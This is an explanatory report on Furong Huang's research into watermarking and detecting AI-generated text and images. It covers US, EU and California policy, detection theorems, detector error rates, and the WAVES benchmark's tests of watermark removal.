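# Furong Huang on watermarks and AI-content detection as governance tools

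## What did US policy in 2023 ask of watermarks, and where does Huang come in?

Furong Huang is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Maryland and a member of TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society. Her TRAILS profile, *Furong Huang*, lists her expertise as trustworthy machine learning, which means building models that stay reliable and interpretable outside the laboratory. Part of her group's research examines how to tell whether a person or an AI system made a text or image, and whether the answer still holds after someone has cropped, compressed, reworded or deliberately disguised it.

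By 2023, image generators could make pictures that passed for human work. The Biden administration made watermarks part of its response, first in a set of voluntary company commitments in July 2023 and then in an executive order that October. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then, legislatures elsewhere had taken up the idea, and companies that fail to mark their AI output can now be fined in the European Union and California.

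### Watermarks, passive detectors and signed metadata

A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI system's operator puts into the output when producing it, and that a matching detector can later find. Tree-Ring, for example, marks images made by diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. *WAVES* (An, Ding, Rabbani and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for image watermarks that Huang co-wrote, describes how Tree-Ring plants a pattern in the starting noise. To check a picture, the detector runs the generation process backwards, estimates that noise and looks for the pattern.

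A passive detector uses the content alone, without a planted signal. With GPTZero, a well-known one for text, a teacher can paste in an essay and get an estimate of whether a machine wrote it. The great attraction of this kind of detection is that it needs no cooperation from the company behind the language model, but it depends on machine prose differing measurably from human prose.

Provenance metadata is a record, attached to a file, of where the content came from and how it has been changed. A cryptographic signature on the record identifies who vouches for it and exposes later tampering. C2PA, which JD Supra's *EU AI Act* mentions as an example of a standard in this area, sets out a common format for such records. The record is stored alongside the picture, not in its pixels, so a screenshot doesn't preserve it. Metadata can also disappear when somebody copies, reformats or re-uploads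 the content, as Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* points out.

With both watermarks and metadata, a positive result is much more informative than a negative one. An image with no mark may be a photograph, it may come from a generator that doesn't add marks, or someone may have removed the mark.

### How to score a detector

Suppose a tester runs a watermark detector on 1,000 marked images and 1,000 unmarked ones. The detector gives every image a score, and the tester picks a threshold above which an image counts as marked. If 950 of the marked images score above the threshold, the true positive rate (TPR) is 95%. If 10 of the unmarked images also score above it, the false positive rate (FPR) is 1%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The same rates apply to passive detectors, with AI-made and human-made items in place of marked and unmarked ones.

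On a platform where people post a million ordinary photographs a day, a false positive rate of 1% would produce 10,000 wrong accusations daily. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) condenses a detector's performance over all thresholds into one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen marked image scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector can have a very high AUROC and still be useless when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose that, in the same 2,000 images, 10 of the unmarked ones score higher than every marked image and the other 990 score lower than every marked image. The AUROC is then 0.99. At an FPR of 1%, the detector catches all the marked images. But a tester who accepts only one false alarm in 1,000 has to set the threshold above every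 marked image's score, so the TPR falls to zero.

An and colleagues therefore reject AUROC and report the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, arguing that wrongly labelling an unmarked image is harmful. Earlier robustness tests they compare with their own used looser measures: AUROC, the TPR at an FPR of 1%, or the share of the hidden message's bits that the detector recovered. A company's or legislator's claim that a watermark is "reliable" is therefore hard to judge without knowing the false positive rate.

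### The July 2023 commitments

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had agreed to voluntary commitments on AI. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (EPIC, 2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The official text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), has eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust, and the fifth covers marking AI-generated content.

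Under it, the companies agreed to develop "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" for audio and visual content that their systems generate. They also promised tools for checking whether an item came from a given company's system. The mark had to identify the service or model that made the content, though not the user. Content that anyone can readily tell from reality was exempt, as were things like the default voices of AI assistants.

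The commitment does not cover text, so it offered nothing to people worried in 2023 about machine-written essays, reviews or news articles. DW's *AI*, a news report on the announcement, listed text among the things the companies would watermark, but then quoted a White House official who said the measure "applies to audio and visual content". The official's description matches the document.

Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only models more powerful overall than any then released, with GPT-4, Claude 2 and, for images, DALL-E 2 among the reference points. The generators people were already using in July 2023 were therefore not covered. The marking duty also applied only to systems that a company introduced after developing its watermarking system, and the White House set no deadline for developing one.

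The document gives no test for whether a mark is "robust". It doesn't list the edits a mark should survive or specify an error rate. The commitments also didn't settle who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as the Associated Press noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), published by PBS. The administration called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations.

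### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its opening principles include a commitment to develop labelling and provenance methods so that Americans can determine "when content is generated using AI and when it is not". That goal requires low error in both directions, so a tool that catches every AI image but also flags many photographs would meet only half of it.

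Section 3(gg) of the order defines watermarking as embedding information that is "typically difficult to remove" in AI outputs to verify their authenticity or their origin, modifications or conveyance. Its examples of outputs are photos, videos, audio clips and text, so the order reached further than the July commitments.

The order's definition includes being "typically" difficult to remove. Whether a watermark is difficult to remove is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the scheme and the skill of the person trying. Even with the qualifier, a reader could easily conclude that durability is part of what a watermark is.

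What the order required in practice was mostly paperwork for federal agencies. Section 4.5 gave the Secretary of Commerce 240 days, until late June 2024, to report on existing standards and tools, and on what might still come, for:

- authenticating content and tracking its provenance;
- labelling synthetic content, for instance with watermarks;
- detecting synthetic content;
- preventing AI systems from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent;
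- testing the software for all of this;
- auditing and maintaining synthetic content.

Within 180 days of that report, the Commerce Department had to develop guidance on the same subjects. Within another 180 days, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, had to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own official content. The council that writes federal purchasing rules had to consider taking the guidance into account. None of these steps required private companies to watermark anything, though the last came closest to pressuring industry because a purchasing rule could have affected firms that sell to the government.

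In response, the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), finished *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* in November 2024. The document surveys technical methods for provenance tracking, watermarking and detection, but it does not set a standard that anyone has to meet.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the law firm MG+M recorded in *Revocation of Executive Order 14110* (2025). The rest of the schedule was still incomplete. If every office had used all its allotted time, the labelling instructions for federal agencies would have been due in June 2025. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump described his predecessor's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

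### The rules in force in December 2026

The European Union now has the broadest marking duty. Article 50(2) of its AI Act, as consolidated in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark and is detectable as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply.

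Article 50(2) requires technical solutions to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", but providers may take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The duty reaches providers outside the EU if people use their output inside it, and fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Source code, very short strings of text and systems that only assist with standard editing are exempt.

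The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* introduces a voluntary code on how to comply, which independent experts drafted and which came out on 10 June 2026. The code generally calls for several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is enough. Slaughter and May, in *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), report that the marks must withstand both ordinary processing, such as screenshots, and malicious attempts to remove or alter them. The code is much more specific than anything in the American documents of 2023.

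The code makes it optional for signatories to offer passive detectors, which recognise AI content after it has lost its marks, because the drafters judged such tools too immature to meet the Act's quality requirements. Text is also a problem for the European scheme. The law covers it, but Mondaq, writing about a draft of the code, gives text as the example of content for which neither metadata nor watermarking may be reliable. Under that draft, the provider would instead keep logs or fingerprints of its output and check suspect passages against them.

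California's AI Transparency Act covers less. It became operative on 2 August 2026 under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025). (*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), an announcement from the office of Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the law, wrongly gives the date as 1 August.) The Act applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio these systems generate, give users the option of a visible label, and offer a free tool for checking whether content came from the provider's own system. These duties don't cover text, as TechInformed notes in *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

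California's wording on durability is the strongest of all. The hidden disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data in what people post and must not knowingly strip it out, as far as is feasible, and sites that offer generative models for download may not knowingly host one that fails to add the disclosures. Some of these rules may change, since lawmakers were already considering amendments when the Act became operative, including Becker's own bill, SB 1000.

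Both statutes require watermarks to be as robust as is feasible, but neither sets a true positive rate, a false positive rate or a list of attacks they must withstand. A provider whose watermark fails can therefore argue that a more robust one was not feasible. Judging that argument requires research of the kind Huang's group does.

### Huang's connection to the policy

Huang's documented connection to the policy is a citation in a 2024 benchmark paper by An and colleagues, on which she is the last of eleven authors. The introduction describes a "strong push" among AI researchers for reliable ways to detect AI-generated content and determine its source, and cites the Executive Office of the President, 2023, very likely for the October order. The citation is fair evidence of what the group considered its work relevant to, but not of Huang's own view of the order or the commitments. She had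 called for regulation in May 2023, but that was two months before the White House announced the commitments, so she can't have been judging them.

The paper also defines a watermark differently from the order. An and colleagues call it "a signal encoded onto an image to signify its source or ownership", which doesn't require the signal to be difficult to remove. They consider robustness an essential property because people have an incentive to remove watermarks, so they tested how robust existing schemes are. Their 26 kinds of attack exposed previously unreported weaknesses.

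Besides testing whether a detector can recognise an image as AI-made, they test whether the hidden message can still identify the user who generated it. The White House's July commitments left this optional, requiring only an identifier for the service or model. Tracing a user is harder because the detector has to pick the right person out of many instead of answering yes or no. It also raises privacy questions that a simple "made by AI" mark avoids.

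## Can AI-written text be detected reliably?

In March and April 2023, two groups in the University of Maryland's computer science department published results on this question that seem to conflict but don't, as Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?*. Soheil Feizi's group argued that detection becomes harder as language models' writing becomes more like people's, and that in the limit it is no better than guessing. Huang's group replied within a month that detection is almost always possible if the detector has enough text. Feizi's group put a limit on what a detector can infer from one text, and Huang's group calculated how many texts from the same source it would take to overcome that limit.

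### The limit on a single text

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), from Feizi's group, relates the accuracy of the best possible detector to the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing. For any set of texts, such as all those containing the word "tapestry", an AI text and a human text each have some probability of falling in the set. TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 if people and the model produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

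A detector with a fixed threshold also picks out a set of texts, namely the ones it flags. Its true positive rate therefore can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. Averaging that limit over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the theorem:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, so even the best possible detector does little better than guessing. At a false positive rate of 1%, it catches at most 11% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

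The theorem doesn't determine how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve, and they offer two experiments in support. In the first, small neural networks learned an artificial language with exactly known probabilities, and the larger networks came closer to it. In the second, the distance between web text and the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell as the model grew across four sizes. Because estimating TV over real sentences is impractical, the group sorted the vocabulary into five classes and compared only the sequences of classes.

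That is weak evidence about current models. Sorting all words into five classes discards most of the information a detector could use, and a model built to help people write may well write differently from them.

An attacker can also deliberately make AI-written text more like human text. When Sadasivan and colleagues ran GPT-2 text through a small paraphrasing model, the AUROC of DetectGPT, a passive detector, fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. A detector that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 output did better, still catching about 92% of the paraphrased texts at a false positive rate of 1%. That fell to 80% if the attacker could try ten paraphrases and keep the one that looked most human.

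### What more text buys

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), the reply on which Huang is the last of six authors, accepts the theorem but applies it to a collection of texts. Its example is a Twitter account that belongs either to a person or to a bot. If the distance for a single post is δ, then by definition there is some set of posts that the bot produces more often than a person does, by a margin of δ. One post is weak evidence, but over many posts the share that falls in the set settles near its expected value, just as enough tosses show that a coin is slightly biased.

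For n independent samples from one source, the distance between the human and AI collections is

TV(n) = 1 − exp(−n·I + o(n))

Here I is the Chernoff information, a fixed number that measures how quickly evidence builds up, and o(n) is a correction that becomes negligible next to n. The distance approaches 1 exponentially fast unless the two distributions are identical. The number of samples needed to reach a target AUROC of ε then grows as

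(1/δ²) · log(1/(1−ε))

For ε = 0.9 the logarithm is about 2.3, so with δ = 0.1 the formula gives 100 × 2.3 = 230 samples. Halving the distance δ to 0.05 quadruples the number of samples to 400 × 2.3 = 920.

Those figures leave out a constant in the group's proof, which raises them to about 300 and 1,200. The proof also assumes that the best detector's AUROC always equals the ceiling in the theorem from Feizi's group, which is not true in general. Without that assumption, the figures are about 460 and 1,840, with the same dependence on δ. An AUROC of 0.9 is also a modest target for a detector used to accuse people. By the same reasoning, about 1,400 samples at δ = 0.1 would bring both the false positive rate and the share of missed bots below 0.1%.

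Chakraborty and colleagues describe this as the number of samples a detector requires, but their proof shows only that this number is sufficient, and sometimes far fewer are enough. Suppose 10% of a bot's posts contain a phrase no person would ever write, and the rest are indistinguishable from human posts. TV is again 0.1, but 16 posts are enough for an AUROC of 0.9, because a single post containing the phrase identifies the bot.

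All these counts assume independent samples, but sentences in an essay depend on one another. The team's second theorem therefore divides the text into groups, for instance by topic, and allows dependence within a group but not across groups. A group of c sentences with dependence of strength ρ, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), adds (c − 1)ρ/δ to the number of sentences needed. The total also includes the square root of the product of the original count and the sum of these additions.

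Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that detection is still possible for any δ above zero. Their formula doesn't fully support this, because the number of sentences it requires grows with the length of the text. With groups of ten sentences, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, each group supplies 10 sentences but raises the requirement by 9 × 0.5/0.1 = 45, so no amount of text satisfies the formula. A detector could avoid this problem by using one sentence from each group and treating those sentences as independent. Detection would then depend on the number of separate topics, and a long text on one topic may be little more useful than a short one.

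### The experiments of 2023

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the idea on text from GPT-2, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama and two sizes of Llama-2 chat model, all of which were surpassed long ago. They gave a model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of news articles from the XSum dataset and Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset, and had it continue each one. The main comparisons used 500 human passages from each dataset and matching texts from GPT-2.

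The group first estimated TV from short word sequences and used it to calculate the best AUROC any detector could achieve. This estimated ceiling rose from 58% for single words to 97% for sequences of six. The 97% figure is probably too high, because most six-word sequences occur only once in a sample this small, so even two sets of human articles would seem to have very little in common.

They then trained a simple classifier on word counts. Its AUROC was 73% when given one passage and 97% when given two from the same source. That gain is surprisingly large, because if a detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width, a second independent sample should raise 73% only to about 81%. The way the group built and trained on its pairs may account for part of the difference. Three ready-made detectors, two from OpenAI and ZeroGPT, improved from around 50% to around 90% as the passages grew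 longer.

When the group paraphrased text with Parrot, a light paraphraser, the detector's performance fell by about 15%, although it still did better on long passages than on short ones. Sadasivan and colleagues also rewrote texts five times in a row with a model about fifty times larger than Parrot. This lowered accuracy from 100% to below 60% for a detector that searches a database of a language model's past outputs.

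Two other tests in the Chakraborty paper sort film reviews into positive and negative, and news into real and fake, to show that a paragraph is easier to classify than a word. Neither test involves AI text. Because the group reports AUROC throughout, its results don't show how many AI texts a detector would catch at the very low false positive rates needed to accuse someone of using AI.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

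Commercial detectors are now much better. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tried two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts from a large benchmark and on new texts from three recent frontier models. Neither made a single error. (Two hundred texts can't establish a very low false positive rate, though: a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still get through 200 without a mistake about 13% of the time.)

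General-purpose models can also detect AI-written text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports near-zero false positive rates on 9,687 human-written English documents. In a sample of 860 documents, the models had to judge separately whether the prose and the ideas came from a person or an AI. GPT-4o (2024) got both right 27% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 59%, and current frontier models 91%.

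These results are strong evidence against the assumption that better models bring TV close to zero. If a detector catches 95% of AI documents with 1% false positives, TV is at least 0.94 for the documents in the test. Language models improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, yet detectors can often still identify AI text from a single document, at least when nobody has tried to disguise it.

Detection results are less clear outside the benchmarks. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its detectors to a false positive rate of 1% on benchmark text and found higher rates on real web pages from before the GPT-3.5 models. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 500 that it had labeled human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, including 108 that Pangram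 had labeled AI-generated and GPTZero labeled human. The comparison does not show which detector was right.

Vendors advertise much better results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text for Pangram and 99.39% overall for GPTZero, both from the companies' own evaluations.

### A social media account and a student essay

Of the policy uses, moderating social media accounts best suits the argument of Huang's group. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a survey that Huang co-wrote, that a moderator can collect many posts from one bot or from a group of identical bots. The samples still have to come from the same source. If the bot's operator has a person write a randomly chosen half of the posts, the distance from human writing halves, from 0.1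 to 0.05 in the example above, and the number of posts needed rises from 230 to 920. An operator could also spread a campaign over hundreds of new accounts with a few posts each, and the moderator would first have to show that the accounts belong together.

Ghosal and colleagues accept that when a student hands in one essay, a detector has no further samples to use. They say that in the worst case, where the essays of a whole class closely resemble a model's, the detector can do no better than chance. The essay's many sentences share a topic and an author, so the detector can't treat them as independent evidence.

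The survey suggests that the teacher set a minimum essay length. It also suggests putting the essay question to a language model many times and looking for submissions that resemble the answers. This works as long as the student pastes in the question mostly unchanged, which the survey treats as a fair assumption. A student who adds lecture notes or asks for a particular style would be harder to catch.

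Mistakes also do more harm here, because a false accusation can damage a student's career. The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common cheating is. Schnell imagines a detector that flags 95% of AI essays and 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays come from AI, it flags 95 of those and 495 honest essays, so only 16% of its flags are correct. If half the essays come from AI, 95% of its flags are correct. A teacher who doesn't know how many students cheat can't tell from a flag alone which of these situations applies.

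### Diverse writers and mixed authorship

Both Maryland theorems compare one known distribution of human writing with one known distribution of AI writing. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, challenges the assumption of a single, known distribution of human writing. Students write differently, and the university usually doesn't know how a particular student writes. A detector therefore has to rule out that any of these students wrote the essay, including those whose natural style is close to a model's.

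Garland shows that a detector's average false positive rate is at least the share of students whose writing lies within a distance δ of AI output, multiplied by the detector's true positive rate minus δ. Suppose 10% of students are within 0.05 and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. The average false positive rate is then at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5%, or 750 false accusations if 10,000 students each submit their own work. If a university instead required a false positive rate of at most 1% for every student, and the nearest student were at a distance of 0.05, the detector could catch at most 6% of AI essays.

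The inequality is sound, but the inputs are hypothetical, as Garland says. The inequality can also be used in reverse, to estimate from a detector's error rates how many honest students could write like AI. If an audit found that a detector caught 95% of AI essays and wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest students' essays, then at most about 0.6% of those students could be within 0.05 of AI output. The low error rates of 2026 suggest that such students are rarer than in Garland's example, though a benchmark average can easily be low even when a small group of students gets most of the errors.

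There is good evidence from 2023 that non-native English writers are such a group. Schnell recounts how Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English-test essays by non-native speakers. The average false positive rate was 61.3%, and 89 of the essays were flagged by at least one detector. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so AI help made the essays look more human. A later study of graduate admissions test essays, by Jiang and colleagues, found near-perfect accuracy and no bias against non-native writers, but the researchers had built their detectors for that test. Feizi shares the concern about students writing in a second language, according to the University of Maryland's *Researchers Develop and Test AI Text-Detector Tools*.

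More text alone doesn't fix this problem. If a student's style is closer to the model's than to the average person's, a detector that compares the text only with those two styles will assign a higher probability to the wrong answer with every page. It also needs samples of the student's own writing. Garland therefore recommends profiles built from several pieces of a student's work, along with drafts and oral examinations, and argues that a detector's score should never be the only evidence of misconduct.

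Schnell challenges a different assumption, that every text is written either by a person or by an AI. One student might write an essay and have a model correct the grammar, another might take an outline from a model and write every sentence, and a third might completely rewrite a model's draft. Whether any of these essays is "AI-written" depends on the definition, and a detector can be very accurate under one definition and useless under another. Schnell's own essay is an example, since GPT-5.6 Pro drafted parts of it and he rewrote most sections.

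This objection has the stronger support in current data. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors had very low false positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a positive. When "mixed" counted too, Pangram's rate was much higher, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold once the researchers also relaxed the confidence threshold. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) also finds high false positive rates, even for Pangram, under some definitions of AI-generated text, and recommends building detectors for specific uses. Detectors are therefore least reliable at the kind of judgement a school needs to enforce a ban on all AI assistance.

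### Huang's own view in May 2023

In May 2023, the University of Maryland interviewed both researchers for *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?* Huang was the more optimistic of the two. She said language models improve as they train on more text, and detectors would do the same if researchers "provide them more samples to learn from". Her point was about training data, whereas her group's theorem concerns how much text the detector has to judge, and assumes a detector that already knows both distributions perfectly. Her co-author Amrit Singh Bedi came closer to the theorem when he recommended analysing whole paragraphs or documents instead of single sentences.

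Feizi thought it "very unlikely" that anyone would develop reliable detectors of AI-generated content. Huang's forecast has been more accurate so far for undisguised text written entirely by a model.

But Huang didn't expect the problem to go away. "It'll be like a constant arms race between generative AI and detectors," she told the University of Maryland, and said she hoped the contest would improve both. She also said that researchers can't "just give up if the detector makes one mistake in one instance", because the public needs protection from the misuse of language models, particularly minorities who already face social biases. Tolerating some mistakes is reasonable when a moderator can review a flagged account and restore it, but harder to accept when a student faces a misconduct hearing. The 2023 evidence on non-native speakers suggests that some of the people Huang wanted to protect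 were also the most likely to be falsely accused.

Huang and Feizi agreed on more than their papers suggest. Both thought then-current detectors were imperfect, and Huang agreed with Feizi that safeguards don't have to be foolproof as long as they make attacks harder. Both expected better results from combining text with images, video and other media. Feizi also mentioned checks that don't depend on content, such as verifying the phone number behind an account.

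Huang also called for "setting ground rules through regulation" and for oversight of language models while researchers worked on detectors, watermarks and other tools. She didn't say in the interview what the rules should be. The survey by Ghosal and colleagues, published that October, suggests concentrating on large companies and exempting smaller ones until their models produce a significant share of all AI text. Determined attackers would use a model without a watermark, but detection would become easy where nobody is trying to hide that text is AI-written.

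## Do invisible image watermarks survive attempts to remove them?

A watermark detector looks for a signal that somebody planted, so it works even if AI images look exactly like photographs. Better image generators therefore don't threaten it in the way that better language models could threaten text detectors under Feizi's theorem. But it can fail if the signal is damaged, either by ordinary handling of the picture or on purpose by someone who wants to pass off an AI image as a photograph. Biden's executive order defined watermarks as typically difficult to remove. Huang's group tested how difficult they are to remove in *WAVES*, its 2024 benchmark.

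### Three watermarks and 26 alterations

The group chose three watermarks that earlier studies had found harder to remove than their rivals. Tree-Ring marks the generator's starting noise. Stable Signature retrains the component that turns the model's internal representation into pixels, so that every image carries a string of bits. StegaStamp uses one neural network to add bits to the finished image and another to read them back. Its designers trained it on heavily distorted images so that the mark would survive even when somebody photographs a picture on a screen.

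The group then altered the marked images in 26 ways, most at several strengths. Twelve were distortions, alone or combined, such as compression, cropping, rotation and blur, many of which happen to images online anyway. Six were regenerations, in which another AI model redraws the image to look much the same. The other eight were adversarial, meaning small changes designed to make a neural network produce wrong output.

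The prompts and the unmarked comparison images came from three datasets of 5,000 images each: pictures made with Stable Diffusion, photographs of everyday scenes, and pictures made with DALL-E 3. A watermark detector should not flag any of the comparison images, even the AI-made ones, because they don't carry its watermark.

Anyone can destroy a watermark by ruining the picture, so An and colleagues recorded the loss of image quality alongside the detection rate. They combined eight standard quality measures into one score. A score of 0.1 marks the 10th percentile of damage among all the altered images in the benchmark, and 0.9 marks the 90th. Because the score is relative, it can rank two alterations but doesn't show whether a person would notice either of them.

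### One false alarm in a thousand

The main result for each test is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Suppose a platform receives a million unmarked images and 10,000 marked ones, and the detector catches 94% of the marked ones. At that false positive rate, it flags 9,400 images correctly and 1,000 wrongly, so about 90% of its flags are right. At a false positive rate of 1%, there would be 10,000 wrong flags, so even if the detector caught every marked image, half its flags would be wrong.

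AUROC hides this difference almost completely. The group's 2023 paper on text detection relied on AUROC, so the image results meet a stricter standard, and readers can't compare the two sets of numbers directly.

The stricter standard of 0.1% allows only five false alarms in a dataset with 5,000 unmarked images, so a few unusual pictures can move the threshold. The test is good enough for ranking watermarks, but a company that scans billions of images would need a far larger one.

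### What the detectors still found

The table shows the share of watermarked images that each detector recognised at a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over all the strengths tested.

| Alteration | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 93% | 79% | 99.8% |
| Cropping and resizing | 33% | 99.5% | 54% |
| Rotation | 38% | 59% | 36% |
| Blur | 56% | 0% | 41% |
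| Regeneration by another model | 61% | 0.1% | 94% |
| Adversarial change aimed at a public component | 45% | 99.8% | 100% |

Regeneration removed the Stable Signature watermark. Afterward, the detector flagged 0.1% of marked images, the same rate at which it flags unmarked ones. The watermark depends on the generator's final component, and regeneration redraws the image using a different model without that component.

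Tree-Ring had a different weakness because its detector relies on a component that anyone can download. The detector uses this component to convert the image back into the generator's internal representation before looking for the pattern. Adversarial changes aimed at the component often made the pattern unreadable with little visible damage to the picture. *WAVES* reports that DALL-E 3 also used a public component of this kind and recommends that companies build their own.

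StegaStamp was the most robust overall. The least damaging attack that reduced Tree-Ring's detection rate to 70% lowered image quality by about 0.1 on the quality scale, compared with about 0.5 for StegaStamp.

That cheapest method for StegaStamp was rotation, which shows a problem with the quality score. Several of its measures compare two images pixel by pixel, so they treat a tilted picture as badly damaged, though a tilted picture is still perfectly good for spreading a false story. An and colleagues describe all three watermarks as relatively robust to distortions. That seems generous when rotations of 9 to 45 degrees left average detection below 60% for every one of them. (The blur figures are less worrying, because much of the blur was strong enough to spoil the picture.)

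These numbers are now dated. They cover research watermarks from 2020 to 2023, mostly against an attacker who doesn't know which watermark an image carries.

### Tracing a user and forging a mark

To find out which customer made an image, the detector compares the message it recovers with every customer's message and picks the closest. With more customers, more wrong messages could be close, so the recovered message must have fewer errors. In a simulation with a million customers, StegaStamp's detector picked the right one for 99.5% of compressed images and 77% of regenerated ones. The figures were 70% and 26% for Tree-Ring, and 54% and zero for Stable Signature.

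Naming the wrong customer is worse than missing a watermark, because it implicates someone who had nothing to do with the image. The test required the detector to name a customer every time. A real operator could reduce the harm by naming nobody when the best match is poor, though this would trace fewer images.

The group tested whether an attacker could frame a chosen person by altering one user's Tree-Ring images so that the detector attributed them to that person. This mostly failed, and the detector attributed the altered images to other users instead. In a system with 100 users, the strongest alteration caused 0.7% of images to be attributed to the intended victim. *WAVES* presents this as a possible direction for future attacks, but it isn't evidence that an attacker could target a particular user. If the alteration had only scrambled the message and the detector had picked a user at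 random, about 1% of the images would have been attributed to the victim.

The group also tested spoofing, which means adding a watermark to an unmarked image so that a detector wrongly identifies it as AI-made. Someone could use this to discredit a genuine photograph. The attempt failed on Tree-Ring even at the highest strength, although the same technique removed marks effectively. An attacker can remove a mark with almost any large enough disturbance to its pattern, but needs the exact pattern to add one.

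This was one technique against one watermark, so it is limited evidence about spoofing in general. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, a survey by Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), treats forgery as an open weakness across the field, because an attacker may be able to copy a valid mark from a genuine AI image onto something else. Making a watermark hard to remove doesn't prevent this and, if anything, makes a forgery more damaging, because the forged mark also survives later edits. Cao, Li and colleagues therefore want designers to tie marks to cryptographic keys, so that only authorised parties can add or check them.

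### What a stronger mark costs

A stronger signal can make a watermark more robust, but it is also easier to see. StegaStamp's designers reported that it can leave visible traces in the image. Watermarks built into the generation process largely avoid such traces, but the two in the benchmark were less robust than StegaStamp. Three watermarks are too few to establish a rule, and An and colleagues think built-in watermarks could become more robust if their designers adopted StegaStamp's training method.

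When they trained Stable Signature's detector on blurred and rotated images, it became better at detecting watermarks in such images, but the quality of the marked images fell slightly. They suggest adding regenerated and adversarially altered images to the training in the same way. For Tree-Ring, they propose a more accurate way of recovering the starting noise, since the existing method makes errors even on unaltered images.

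Two of their proposals would work with almost any watermark. The first is error correction, which adds redundant bits so that the detector can repair a damaged message. In the simplest version, the encoder writes every bit three times and the detector takes a majority vote. If an edit independently flips each copy with 10% probability, the vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But the message is three times as long, so the designer has to hide more signal in the image or accept fewer distinct messages.

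The second is to put several watermarks in the same image, so that an alteration that removes one may leave another. But using more detectors can cause more false alarms. If two detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images, and a platform acts on either one, the combined rate can reach 0.2%. To get back to 0.1%, the platform has to make each detector stricter, and each will then miss more marked images.

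### The contest of 2024

Most attackers in the benchmark applied ready-made techniques without adapting them to the watermark. Huang's group and its partners then invited other researchers to do better in Erasing the Invisible (2024), a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Entrants had to remove invisible watermarks from a set of images while keeping the images intact. Huang, a lead organiser, wanted to find out "how well watermarks could withstand real-world manipulation", she said in the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Organize NeurIPS Competition to Improve AI Watermarks*.

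The contest had two tracks. In the "black-box" track, entrants received marked images and no information about the watermark. Erasing the Invisible explains that companies often keep their methods secret to protect them. In the "beige-box" track, each image was labelled with the type of watermark but not its settings. The contest used eight watermarking pipelines, from old and basic to state of the art. A formula scored each entry on image quality and on detection, again at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Human judges checked the leading entries so that nobody could win by gaming the formula.

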